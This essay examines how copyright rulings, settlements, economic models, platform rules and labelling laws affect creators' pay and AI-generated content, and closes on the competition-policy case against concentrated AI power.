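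Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 books a year. A developer trains a model on her novels and thousands of others, and its customers use the model to publish so many new romances that her sales fall to 7,000, though none of the new books copies her sentences. Alsup would not count the 3,000 lost sales against the developer. He compared such complaints to objecting that teaching children to write will lead to competing books. Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026) explains that he found the training had not produced infringing substitutes for the authors' works.

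Chhabria thought the lost sales could decide the case. He called this harm market dilution. According to Legal Newsline, he treated AI differently from a school because AI can produce "literally millions of secondary works" with very little time or creativity. He expected famous authors to be fairly safe. According to Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge*, he worried more about AI books preventing "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed.

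Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued had barely raised the dilution argument. Winters and Mechling (2025) note in *From Input to Impact* that any meaningful evidence of dilution would have let their case proceed. Meta had data showing no effect on their sales. The book-market studies described earlier are closer to the evidence Chhabria wanted, but they measure the effect of all AI books together, and an author would still have to connect her losses to the developer she was suing. Other judges may also reject the theory itself, which Mass Law Blog argues has no counterpart in the copyright statute or earlier cases.

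The two judges did agree that authors can't count the licence fees they might have charged for training as market harm. Chhabria considered that reasoning circular, because a fee is owed only if training isn't fair use, which is the question the court has to decide.

### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 works. Lawyers' fees, expenses and an administrative reserve total about $122 million, which leaves around $2,860 per work for authors and publishers to divide. Rights holders had claimed for 91.3% of the works by April. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reports that the first payments were due by 15 November.

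Under the settlement, authors can still sue over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) says that some authors and publishers who opted out are suing separately. Two law firms have appealed their exclusion from the lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

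Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment is less than two weeks of the company's revenue at its 2026 rate, but it is a large sum for authors. It doesn't give them a continuing income from training, because Anthropic was paying for piracy. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys a second-hand copy of each book for $10 and scans it owes the authors nothing. *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win* (Lee, 2025) therefore calls the decision a blueprint for developers that want to train lawfully.

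### Rulings since then

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. ROSS Intelligence had trained a competing search tool on editors' summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. The court held that this wasn't fair use. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, the court found harm both to Westlaw's existing business and to a developing market for licensing the summaries as training data.

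The court said that ROSS's tool differed from generative AI because it only retrieved existing passages, so the ruling doesn't settle the cases about chatbots. But the court counted lost licensing opportunities, which both California judges had refused to do. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that the decisions might be reconciled if licensing evidence matters only when a court has already found that the training wasn't very transformative. If more courts accept such evidence, each licence a developer signs could help the next creator prove that a market exists, which would give developers a reason not to sign.

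The largest open dispute combines lawsuits by news publishers and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI asked a New York court on 4 September to rule that training on news articles is fair use, and the court had not ruled by early November, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), an automated news summary. On 4 December an appeals court, the Second Circuit, revived two media companies' claims against OpenAI. Weld (2026) reports in *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* that the court accepted their theory that removing copyright information from articles amounts to traditional infringement.

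Film studios are suing over outputs as well. *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (Clough, 2026) reports that a judge was inclined in November to let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. argue that the image generator Midjourney encouraged its users to infringe. Those studios own famous characters that a court can recognise in a picture, but an illustrator with a distinctive way of drawing trees has no such claim, because copyright doesn't protect style.

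### Europe and Britain

In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets companies freely analyse works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. The opt-out is much more useful to a newspaper that controls its own website than to an illustrator whose pictures are all over other people's sites.

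Courts in Germany and Britain have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, because OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and could reproduce them. The court held that the copyright exception for analysing works didn't cover this memorisation. A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator was an infringing copy, because the model didn't store Getty's pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. A country's licensing rules may therefore do little for its creators if developers can train a model abroad and sell it in that country.

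In December 2024, the British government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's. Musicians and authors campaigned against it, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

### Existing licences and levies

Some developers already pay creators, though courts haven't settled whether they must. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book to let an AI company train on their work for three years. This resembles a system of individual rights, except that a large publisher negotiated the deal. In September 2025 the Swedish music society STIM launched a collective licence for AI training.

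The music industry has used collective payment for over a century. ASCAP and BMI license public performances in the United States on behalf of songwriters, so a bar doesn't have to find the author of every song it plays. Once a song is on sale, the law also lets anyone record a version of it under a compulsory licence, for a set fee and without the songwriter's permission. Compulsory licensing makes songs easy to use, but it requires someone to set the fee.

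A levy is even simpler to run. Many European countries charge a small levy on phones and hard drives because people use them to copy music and films, and collecting societies divide the proceeds. At OpenAI's current revenue, a 1% levy would raise about $500 million a year, or $500 each if shared equally among a million creators. Nobody would need to trace which works trained which model, but a creator would receive the same $500 whether she spent two weeks or ten years on a novel.

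### Why one big buyer pays too little

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to argue that neither free use of creators' work nor individual rights over it will produce enough good human work. In the model, a developer wants the best response to a user's request, such as the bedtime story that would most please a particular child. Each creator's work gives the developer an imperfect clue to that response, and more effort by the creator makes the clue more accurate. The developer combines the clues and earns more as its responses improve.

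The developer first offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and the creator then decides how much effort to put in. Economists call this market a monopsony because it has only one buyer, who can push down the price.

Suppose each day a writer works is worth $1,000 to a developer. Her first day costs her $10, and each further day costs $10 more than the one before, because she has to give up increasingly valuable things to find the time. She works until another day would cost her more than the developer pays.

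| Daily rate | Days she works | Value to developer | Her pay | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 25 | $25,000 | $6,250 | $18,750 |
| $500 | 50 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| $750 | 75 | $75,000 | $56,250 | $18,750 |
| $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

The efficient amount is 100 days, since each of those days is worth at least as much to the developer as it costs her. But the developer offers $500 a day and gets 50 days. It would pay $600 for a fifty-first day alone, but it would have to raise the rate for the other fifty as well.

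In Dai and colleagues' model, the developer pays nothing under free use, and the writer does no work. This is too pessimistic about real writers, who also earn money from readers. Because the model leaves out readers, it can show how training payments affect effort but not how much work people would do without them.

### The originality penalty

A second hypothetical writer has the same costs as the first but follows fashion. If every story in his genre has a happy ending, his do too, and he misjudges any child who would prefer a sad one. Hard work makes him better at the usual kind of story, but it can't correct this fault, which everyone else in the genre shares. We can assume that his work would never be worth more than $25,000 to the developer, however many days he put in.

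In Dai and colleagues' formulas, β measures how closely a writer follows the trend. With the costs above, the efficient number of days for each writer is

100 × (1 − βΛ)²

and the number that the developer buys is

50 × (1 − βΛ)²

Λ adjusts for the fault that trend-following writers share. If the original writer has a β of 0 and the conventional writer has a β of 1, then Λ = d/(25 + d), where d is the number of days the conventional writer works. Λ is 0.5 if he works the efficient 25 days, and about 0.41 if he works the 17.4 days that the developer buys.

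| | Original writer | Conventional writer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient days | 100 | 25 |
| Days the developer buys | 50 | 17.4 |
| Share of the efficient amount | 50% | 70% |
| Daily rate | $500 | $174 |

The developer cuts the original writer's work by half but the conventional writer's by only 30%, a gap that Dai and colleagues call the originality penalty. The conventional writer's first few days are worth much more than his later ones, so a developer that buys less from him soon starts to lose valuable days and stops cutting. Each of the original writer's days is worth the same $1,000, so the developer cuts her work further.

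The name is a little misleading, since the original writer still earns the higher daily rate. Her penalty is that she falls further below what would be best for everyone. The rule has exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, the developer buys more than the efficient amount from a heavy imitator to make up for the better work it isn't buying from someone else. The penalty can also reverse for writers whose work is almost redundant.

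"Original" also has a narrow meaning in the model. A writer who ignores the trend gives a more accurate clue about what users want, and doing so takes no extra effort. A strange, difficult novel that few people ask for is original in the ordinary sense, but nothing in the model suggests a developer would value it at $1,000 a day.

### How a better model can spoil its own training data

Dai and colleagues next consider what happens over time. They assume that conventional creators rely more on AI as it improves, so their work becomes more alike, and that the developer later trains on this work. They also assume that the developer can't tell original work from conventional work when buying, so it pays the same price for both.

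This holds down the price for everyone. Suppose conventional work has become so repetitive that another day of it is worth nothing, while a day of original work is still worth $1,000. If nine out of ten days on offer are conventional, an average day is worth $100, and the developer won't pay more than that. The original writer from the example would then work 10 days instead of 50, or leave for a better-paid job. Raising the price wouldn't help much, because in the model a higher price attracts conventional creators more readily than original ones.

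If all the original creators leave, the AI's accuracy has a ceiling. Call the ceiling K, and let λ measure how strongly better AI makes conventional work more alike. In a simple case, with the paper's other two quantities set to 1,

λK² + K = 1

If λ is 0, the ceiling is 1. If λ is 2, the ceiling is 0.5, and the developer can't exceed it by buying more conventional work. Dai and colleagues call this the curse of precision. Unlike model collapse, described earlier, which comes from training on AI output, it limits a developer who keeps buying new human work.

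The experiments give some support to the idea that people who use AI produce more similar work, though varied prompts reduced the effect. The assumption that people share larger errors as the AI they copy becomes more accurate is weaker, because people who copy a nearly perfect answer should share hardly any error. The developer would still learn nothing new from their copies, so the price could fall for that reason instead.

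The result also depends on the developer paying every creator the same price. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original creators would have no reason to leave if the developer could recognise their work and pay more for it. They also assume that the developer cares only about immediate profit. A company that planned ten years ahead might pay original creators to stay.

### A data intermediary and its two-part payment

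Dai and colleagues propose a data intermediary, a body that bargains with the developer on behalf of all the creators and divides the payment among them. It first has to get each writer to work the efficient number of days, which in the example means paying the original writer $1,000 a day and the conventional writer $250.

If the developer paid those rates, it would spend $106,250 on work worth $112,500 to it. That leaves $6,250, far less than the $32,230 it earns by dealing with each writer separately, so it would refuse. The intermediary solves this with a two-part payment made up of a daily rate and a fixed sum. The daily rate determines how much people work. The fixed sum stays the same however many days they work, so it moves money between them without affecting their effort.

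Suppose that the intermediary costs nothing to run and has as much bargaining power as the developer, and that everyone goes back to separate deals if talks fail. Under Dai and colleagues' formulas, the two sides split the extra value equally, and most of the writers' half goes to the original writer because she contributes more. In the table, a writer's gain is her pay minus the cost of her time.

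| | Separate deals | With the intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Original writer's gain | $12,500 | $18,030 |
| Conventional writer's gain | $1,510 | $2,550 |
| Developer's profit | $32,230 | $38,800 |
| Total | $46,240 | $59,380 |

Everyone is better off because the writers do more of the work that is worth doing. Dai and colleagues say the fixed sum can be a subsidy or a fee, and here, surprisingly, it is a fee. The original writer earns $100,000 in daily pay and then gives back about $32,000, which mostly goes towards a rebate for the developer. They reject a version in which the developer charges such fees, partly because creators would be suspicious of a buyer who wanted money from them. An intermediary could deduct the fee from the writer's pay, but might still have trouble explaining it to her.

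### Whether the assumptions hold

Real creators can deal with several developers, so assuming a single buyer is an exaggeration. More buyers wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, though, because they can all train on the same book. Suppose two developers each value a day of the original writer's work at $1,000 and both can use whatever she writes. The efficient amount is then 200 days. But each developer also benefits from the writing that the other's payments encourage, so by the same reasoning as before, each offers only $333 a day. She works about 67 days, which is more than before but only a third of the efficient amount.

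An unknown novelist would earn more if developers had to compete for an exclusive licence, since they would bid the price up to $1,000 a day. But then only one developer could train on her work. Large catalogue owners can also resist a buyer's power in ways she can't, so this economic model fits her situation better than News Corp's.

The assumption of full information is harder to defend. The intermediary has to know how original each writer is, how much effort they make, and what they would earn elsewhere. A conventional writer who could pass as original would quadruple their daily rate. Music societies can count how often a station plays a song, but nobody can easily count how often a model "uses" a novel. Researchers have methods for estimating how much one piece of training data improves a model, but these value existing works, and the intermediary would also need to encourage new ones.

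Prices will be harder to set if training becomes the main use of human work. An intermediary can now start from what a book earns in shops, but it would no longer have that starting point if most people stopped buying books and asked AI for stories instead.

Dai and colleagues also assume that the intermediary serves its members faithfully. A real one might spend too much on itself or favour the large publishers on its board. The Bartz class action worked rather like a temporary intermediary, because a few lawyers bargained over 482,000 works at once. About 8% of the fund went to fees and costs, and the gross payment was the same for every eligible work, however original. Equal payment was a sensible way to settle piracy claims, but it wouldn't do much to encourage original writing.

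Finally, creators have to join. In the example, if the intermediary could withhold both writers' work, an equal split would leave the developer with about $29,690, less than it gets from separate deals. The developer would therefore have a reason to sign up writers one by one before the intermediary did. Dai and colleagues leave open whether the law should make membership compulsory, but they expect that the intermediary would need an exemption from competition law, since it would set prices for creators who are supposed to compete.

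### Which outputs depend on one creator

The law could require payment only for outputs that depend on a particular work, rather than for everything a model learns from. Courts now ask whether an output is substantially similar to an existing work, so a model can imitate a novelist's style as long as it doesn't copy her sentences. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes adding a second test to existing law, under which an output infringes on a work if the AI couldn't have generated it without that work in its training data.

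For example, suppose novels differ only in how bleak they are, on a scale from 1 to 10. The existing novels are at 1, 3, 6 and 10, and an AI can write anything between the least and most bleak novels in its training data. Without the novel at 10, it couldn't write anything above 6, and without the novel at 1, it couldn't write anything below 3. Only outputs between 3 and 6 are therefore permissible, which is a third of the full range.

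Now someone publishes a novel at 8. The AI can reach 8 without the novel at 10, so the permissible range grows to 3–8. Liang and Lu prove that adding works never shrinks this range, as long as each claim concerns a single work. This creates a loophole, because publishing an AI imitation of the bleakest author at 8 would make further imitations of her permissible if the law treated the first as an ordinary work. Liang and Lu recognise that few creators could prove that an AI depends on their work if the rule took effect after the market had filled with imitations.

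Creators could recover some protection by making claims together. Suppose two novelists whose books are at 8 and 10 do this. If the AI had trained on neither book, it couldn't go above 6, so the two novelists have a joint claim to outputs between 6 and 8 that neither had alone.

The test's long-run protection depends on how often people create radically new work. Liang and Lu show that if new works only gradually extend what came before, almost everything AI can generate eventually becomes permissible, because there are so many ways to reach it. If breakthroughs keep happening, as they may in literary fiction, the writers who make them can keep their claims. The test would therefore do least for writers of fairly ordinary genre novels, even though AI books compete with them directly.

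It would also be hard to apply. A court can't ask a developer to retrain a huge model without one novel to see what changes. Liang and Lu suggest either estimating the effect of removing a work or comparing the model with others that never trained on it. The comparison seems more practical, but only if developers keep reliable records of their training data.

### Creators can be paid and still lose their customers

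A model can replace creators even if they were paid for the work it was trained on. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator partly on pictures from its own stock library and pays the contributors a bonus. A customer can now generate a picture with Firefly instead of buying one from those contributors.

Paying creators might even speed up their displacement. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* presents a model in which payments that keep creators working can also help keep AI good enough to take their customers.

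Individual rights won't usually make developers pay for this loss. Suppose there are 1,000 illustrators, and a developer needs portfolios from any 600 of them to build a generator that will cost every illustrator $5,000 a year. An illustrator who refuses still loses the $5,000 if 600 others accept, so each is better off taking an offer of $500. The developer then pays $300,000 once for a generator that costs the illustrators a total of $5 million a year.

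An intermediary that represented all 1,000 illustrators could hold out for the full $5 million a year, provided the developer couldn't use old pictures or foreign portfolios instead. If the generator were worth $8 million a year to the developer, the developer would pay that $5 million. The illustrators would have their money, but clients would still have stopped hiring them.

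## Rules for platforms and AI products

A stock-image site can fill up with AI pictures even if developers pay illustrators for their portfolios. Zhang and Zhang argue more generally that settling every copyright claim over training data could still leave audiences worse off, because they would have many more works to search through. Platforms already restrict some of this output, and governments have begun to regulate how it is marked and how chatbots behave.

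### What music services and Amazon do now

Deezer uses its detector to find fully AI-generated tracks, tags them, and leaves them out of its recommendations and playlists. Wendel says that Deezer pays nothing for streams it finds to be fraudulent, but has not decided whether to stop paying for all AI songs. An AI song that real people play can therefore still earn royalties. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*, reports that the company also plans to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody has played for several months.

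Spotify's main label, an "AI Persona" badge, describes the artist. Since mid-September 2026, it has appeared on profiles that present a realistic person who doesn't exist. Artists can declare this themselves, and Spotify marks others as "Likely AI Persona" after a review, according to Exame's *Música feita por IA no Spotify* (2026). Spotify doesn't recommend their music unless a listener has shown interest, for example by following them.

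Spotify says the badge concerns an artist's public identity, not how the music was made. A guitarist who plays every note but uses an AI-generated face as her public image can therefore lose recommendations, while a man who generates two hundred albums with AI and releases them under his own name and photograph gets no badge.

Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* describes a Spotify filter for mass uploads, duplicates, and tracks made just over 30 seconds long to collect royalties. In 2026, Spotify stopped recommending more than 50 million tracks that it considered spam or low-quality AI music, according to Mediasat's *Spotify перестав рекомендувати понад 50 млн неякісних ШІ-треків* (2026). Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (2026) objects that listeners can still come across such tracks, because Spotify hasn't necessarily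 deleted them and offers no switch to hide AI music.

YouTube Music began labelling AI songs on 14 October 2026. The label is only for songs "primarily" created by AI (McNeal, *Hate AI songs?*, 2026). YouTube combines its own detection with declarations from its music partners (ETV Bharat, *YouTube Music Introduces Labels To Help Listeners Spot AI-Generated Songs*, 2026). Apple Music has relied on voluntary tags from the companies that supply its music, and planned to add "Made With AI" labels by the end of the year.

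| Service | Main rule for AI music | Can the music earn money? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube Music | Label if AI made most of the song | Yes |
| Spotify | Badge for invented artists, and no recommendations by default | Yes, once a track passes 1,000 plays |
| Deezer | Tag for fully AI tracks, and no recommendations | Yes, except from fraudulent streams |
| Tidal | Label for fully AI tracks, which listeners can switch off | No |
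| Bandcamp | Ban on music made wholly or substantially by AI | No |

In September 2023, Amazon's Kindle store began requiring authors to declare AI-generated text, pictures and translations, but it didn't show these declarations to readers. Authors who used AI only to edit or improve their own writing didn't have to declare it. Amazon also limited each author to three new titles a day, which still allows more than a thousand books a year.

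### Which rules a platform would adopt anyway

A streaming service that pays out a fixed share of its income in proportion to plays doesn't save money by catching fraud. If bots playing AI songs account for 2% of streams, other musicians lose about 2% of their royalties, but the service pays out the same total. It still has good reason to act against fraud, because it depends on record companies for its music and on listeners for its subscriptions. According to Engadget, Spotify said in October that listeners had been skipping or ignoring tracks it classed as slop, and that they complained less once it stopped recommending those tracks.

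Platforms have little reason to ban AI songs that people enjoy. Engadget cites a report that the ten most popular AI artists on Spotify had earned about $2.4 million, and removing them would annoy their listeners. Spotify and YouTube are also working on AI music tools of their own, which gives them another reason to allow AI music. The Los Angeles Times' *Spotify to label ‘AI personas’ and exclude AI music from personal recommendations* (2026) describes a Spotify licensing deal for a tool that will let fans make AI remixes and covers, and YouTube is testing a tool that imitates the voices of artists who have agreed to take part.

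Bandcamp is in a better position than larger services to ban AI music. It sells music directly to fans, many of whom go there to support musicians, so a ban loses it few sales and helps it stand out. Tidal's refusal to pay for fully AI-generated tracks leaves more money for other musicians without necessarily costing Tidal anything. Deezer can use its strict policy to advertise the AI detector it sells.

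Amazon probably has the weakest incentive to be strict. It takes a share of each sale, so even a cookbook that sells five copies brings in a little money, while readers have to spend time searching past it. Amazon would lose money only if readers became frustrated enough to buy fewer books or shop elsewhere.

Defenders of markets can fairly point out that music services introduced most of these rules without being legally required to, and that listeners can choose between strict and lenient services. But the rules that pay for themselves are mainly those against fraud and unwanted works. These rules do much less to help a musician who loses her audience to a popular AI band.

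### Musicians flagged by mistake

At the error rate Deezer claims, a service receiving 90,000 human-made tracks a day would wrongly flag up to nine, or about 3,300 a year. How much this hurts a musician depends on the penalty and how well known she is. A famous singer would lose few listeners and could easily get the mistake corrected. For a newcomer, losing recommendations could be nearly as bad as deletion, since hardly anyone searches for her by name.

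Spotify notifies artists when it applies its badge and lets them appeal. Tiffany Naiman, who directs music industry programmes at UCLA, told the Los Angeles Times that she wanted to know how the company would tell real artists from fake ones and whether it would mislabel some real ones. Spotify is starting with artists above a certain audience size, so for now it won't mislabel the smallest human acts or catch small fake ones. It also plans to let listeners report suspicious profiles, which could expose more fakes but could also let a rival's fans harass a real singer.

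Some rules don't rely on AI detectors. Spotify pays royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays, and likely AI tracks fall short of that minimum ten times as often as others, according to Mediasat. A fraudster whose bots play 10,000 songs 100 times each therefore earns nothing. If he concentrates the same million plays on 1,000 songs, he can reach the minimum, but the pattern is easier to spot. An honest musician whose song gets 900 plays also goes unpaid, though she loses only a few dollars. Deezer's plan to delete unplayed tracks could harm honest musicians more, because listeners can't discover a deleted song.

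Mixed works are harder to classify than fully AI ones. Sam Duboff, who helps set Spotify's policy on artists, says in TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026) that the line between AI music and other music is one of the main difficulties. YouTube's partners can describe a song as fully AI, partly AI or not AI. Adding a live guitar solo to a generated song can change it from fully AI to partly AI. If the label appears only on songs made "primarily" with AI, creators have a reason to add just enough live playing to avoid it.

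Spotify's AI Credits handle such songs better because artists can say which vocals or instruments came from AI. Artists submit tens of thousands of these credits a day, which suggests that many don't mind disclosing their use of AI. But the credits are voluntary, so anyone who wants to pass off AI vocals as their own can leave out the credit.

### A tax on congestion

Zhang and Zhang propose taxing AI works for the extra searching they cause. In their model, each consumer's loss from congestion is

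β ln(1 + ηD)

D is the volume of AI works, β measures how much the clutter bothers people, and η sets how quickly clutter builds up. The natural logarithm, ln, means that each extra work adds a little less congestion than the one before. The tax on a work equals the congestion it adds:

tax = βη / (1 + ηD)

In an example with invented numbers, a bookshop has 1,000 readers, D is measured in thousands of AI books, β is $2 and η is 1. If the shop already has 1,000 AI books, adding one more costs each reader a tenth of a cent in extra searching, or $1 across all readers.

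| AI books on sale | Congestion cost per reader | Tax on one more book |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $2.00 |
| 1,000 | $1.39 | $1.00 |
| 3,000 | $2.77 | $0.50 |
| 9,000 | $4.61 | $0.20 |

A tax based on the current volume of AI works would be weakest in the shops that AI has flooded most. Someone who expects to make 40 cents from a generated cookbook won't publish it if the tax is $1, but will if the tax is 20 cents. Zhang and Zhang avoid this problem by basing the tax on the best volume of AI works instead.

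But their formula doesn't always identify the best number of AI books. Suppose each one is worth 40 cents to society before counting congestion. The tax equals 40 cents when there are 4,000 AI books, which is the worst possible number. Each book up to that point does more harm than good, but later ones add so little clutter that their value outweighs the harm. The formula works only if the value of each extra book falls faster than the clutter it adds, which is plausible if the books are near copies of one another.

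The shape of the congestion cost therefore matters a lot, but Zhang and Zhang assume it rather than measure it. If searching is more like driving, where one more car does the most harm on a busy road, the tax should rise with volume. They also chose their baseline value of β so that more AI would first help people and then hurt them, so we can't use the model to determine whether real markets have reached the harmful stage.

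A tax on AI works also gives people a reason to lie about using AI. A platform could avoid this by charging a flat fee for every upload. At $1 a title, a novelist who publishes two books a year would pay $2, and someone who uploads two hundred cookbooks would pay $200. The platform wouldn't need to detect AI use, and it could refund the fee for books that sold well, so that the fee fell mainly on works few people wanted. The fee would not slow an AI novelist whose books sold.

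As an alternative, Zhang and Zhang suggest a secure label for human creators, so that people could search only verified works. Their example is a digital proof that an account belongs to a real person. That would stop bots from opening accounts, but the man with the cookbooks would still pass because he is a real person. Spotify's "Verified" badge, which more than 300,000 musicians have, also applies to the artist rather than to each song.

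### A bonus that needs no detector

In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, the platform pays a fixed bonus for every work whose revenue passes a threshold, whether a person or AI made it. High revenue shows that audiences want more works of that kind than they can find.

For example, suppose half of an audience of 100 wants pictures of Shiba Inus and half wants poodles. There are 100 artists, similarly divided. Each can spend $15 drawing the breed they like, or get a picture from AI at no cost. The AI makes poodles nine times out of ten, and pictures of the scarcer breed earn more. If there were 50 pictures of each breed, every picture would bring in $100, of which the platform would keep $85 and the artist $15. The model's formulas then give these results:

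| Bonus per qualifying picture | Shiba pictures out of 100 | AI pictures out of 100 | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 95 | $7,834 |
| $9 | 28 | 80 | $8,025 |
| Just under $16.67 | Almost 50 | 56 | $7,667 |

A $9 bonus for pictures that earn their creators at least $20 is close to the most profitable option for the platform. It doubles the number of Shiba pictures but leaves far fewer than the audience wants. A larger bonus with a lower threshold could bring the number close to 50, but the platform would then earn less than if it paid no bonus.

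A bonus of this kind can't restore the balance exactly unless the AI already produces the mix that audiences want. If there were 50 pictures of each breed, they would all earn the same, so either all of them would get the bonus or none would. Artists would then be better off using AI, which costs them nothing, and there would again be too many pictures of poodles. Even when the mix is almost right, more than half of the pictures come from AI, so the bonus does more for variety than for artists' jobs.

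Better AI weakens the platform's reason to pay artists a bonus. If the AI made poodles only 80% of the time, the platform would earn the most by paying no bonus and letting every artist use AI. But a bonus can help keep later AI models useful. In a ten-round simulation, each new model trained on the previous round's works. Without a bonus, the models drifted towards a kind of work that few people wanted. The best bonus tested raised the platform's total profit by about 8%.

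These results depend on strong assumptions. People in the model don't care who made a picture, and AI pictures are as good as human ones. Each creator makes at most one work, which rules out the mass production that Zhang and Zhang want to tax. Creators also can't steer the AI towards the scarcer kind of picture without extra effort. This last assumption is more reasonable for details of style or mood that are hard to put into a prompt than for the breeds in the example, since anyone can ask an image generator for a Shiba Inu.

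The platform in the paper's examples keeps 85% or 90% of the revenue, compared with the 30% to 45% the paper gives as typical of companies such as YouTube. The proof that this kind of bonus is the most profitable doesn't cover shares that high. In practice, fraudsters could also use bots to push their works over the threshold. But a human artist who misses the bonus loses nothing else and isn't accused of using AI.

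### Marks that the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to put a machine-readable mark on the text, pictures, sound and video that their systems generate. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, though the European Commission had proposed a February 2027 deadline for systems already on the market. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

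The Act imposes lighter duties on people who publish AI works. They have to disclose deepfakes, but for clearly artistic works they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. They also have to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the Act, a novelist who generates a romance with AI generally doesn't have to tell her readers, and Amazon doesn't have to show them the mark.

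China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, go further by making platforms check files for marks of AI generation. A platform has to label a work as AI-generated if its file carries a mark, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader says so, and as suspected if the platform finds other signs. These labels convey uncertainty better than a simple yes or no. The "suspected" label could still hurt an illustrator who made the drawing herself, because a cautious client may not wait for her to prove it.

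Marks are safer for human creators than detectors, since a picture that no AI system has touched shouldn't have a mark. But people can remove some marks by editing a file or taking a screenshot, as *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* points out, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a person made the work. Works that combine human and AI contributions are also a problem. The European rule exempts tools that only help with standard editing, which should protect a photographer who uses AI to remove a speck of dust, but people could easily disagree about whether it protects one who replaces the sky.

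### Chatbots that have to let people go

Companion chatbots are easier to regulate in one respect, because the company knows that its product is AI. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to tell users that they aren't talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. California's, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are children that the chatbot is AI, and suggest taking a break. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide.

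These laws do little about the manipulative goodbyes described earlier. Someone who uses a companion for an hour each evening may never reach the three-hour reminder, and probably already knows the companion is AI. An early version of California's bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards, which can make a product habit-forming, but legislators removed that part.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. An earlier draft, published in December 2025, dealt with attention more directly. It would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. It also barred companies from designing services to replace social contact or make users dependent, and barred emotional companions from obstructing people who want to leave.

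An inspector could test the last of these rules by saying goodbye to a chatbot a few hundred times and reading the replies, much as researchers did in studying companion apps. The rule against dependence is much harder to enforce, because lonely people may use a chatbot heavily whatever its design, and each small design change may look harmless on its own.

A rule about how companion apps handle goodbyes also binds rival companies equally, so none loses users' time to the others by obeying it. But it works only for companies the law can reach, and a teenager can easily download an app from abroad.

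## Competition policy, public funding and democratic oversight

A ban on manipulative goodbyes addresses a harm caused by competition, but some economists worry more about too little competition. If one developer sold nearly all AI, an illustrator would have no one else to license her portfolio to, and a publisher would have no one else to rent a model from.

These diagnoses lead to opposite remedies, and each can be right about a different harm. Suppose the number of chatbot companies rises from two to ten. A film studio can then get a lower price by threatening to switch, but a company that refuses to make cliffhanger serials risks losing viewers to nine rivals instead of one. More owners also don't necessarily offer more kinds of programme, as was the case with Steiner's radio stations.

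### The case against a few powerful firms

Carvalho expects AI to concentrate the economy if the best systems remain expensive and depend on secret know-how. Governments facing slow growth and worried about China would exempt leading developers from ordinary rules, including copyright law. They would also finance these companies, protect them from spies and perhaps limit the number of competitors. With cheap capital and light regulation, the favoured companies could buy their suppliers and customers until they controlled much of the economy.

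AI developers could also take other firms' profits without buying the firms. Suppose a studio replaces its writers, who cost $10 million a year, with a model that costs $2 million. Once the writers have found other jobs, the developer can raise its price to $9 million and the studio will still pay. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It arises only if the studio can't get a similar model for less elsewhere, so if several developers sell similar models, they would have to raise prices together.

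Carvalho thinks this wealth would turn into political power through lobbying, donations and investment in persuasion. A developer could also refuse service to a newspaper that criticised it, or give the paper a slightly worse model, which would be hard to prove.

He became less sure of this forecast in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model. If anyone can run human-level AI at home, developers lose much of their power. But profits could then go to companies that build products on top of the models, much as Google and Amazon gained more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment. A dominant music service could still decide which songs people hear, even if a hundred companies made the models.

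### What competition policy could change

Since the 1970s and 1980s, American competition authorities have focused on protecting consumers from high prices and poor service. Carvalho wants them to return to the older aim of limiting private power. Senator John Sherman, after whom the 1890 antitrust law is named, feared that men who controlled whole industries would become as powerful as kings.

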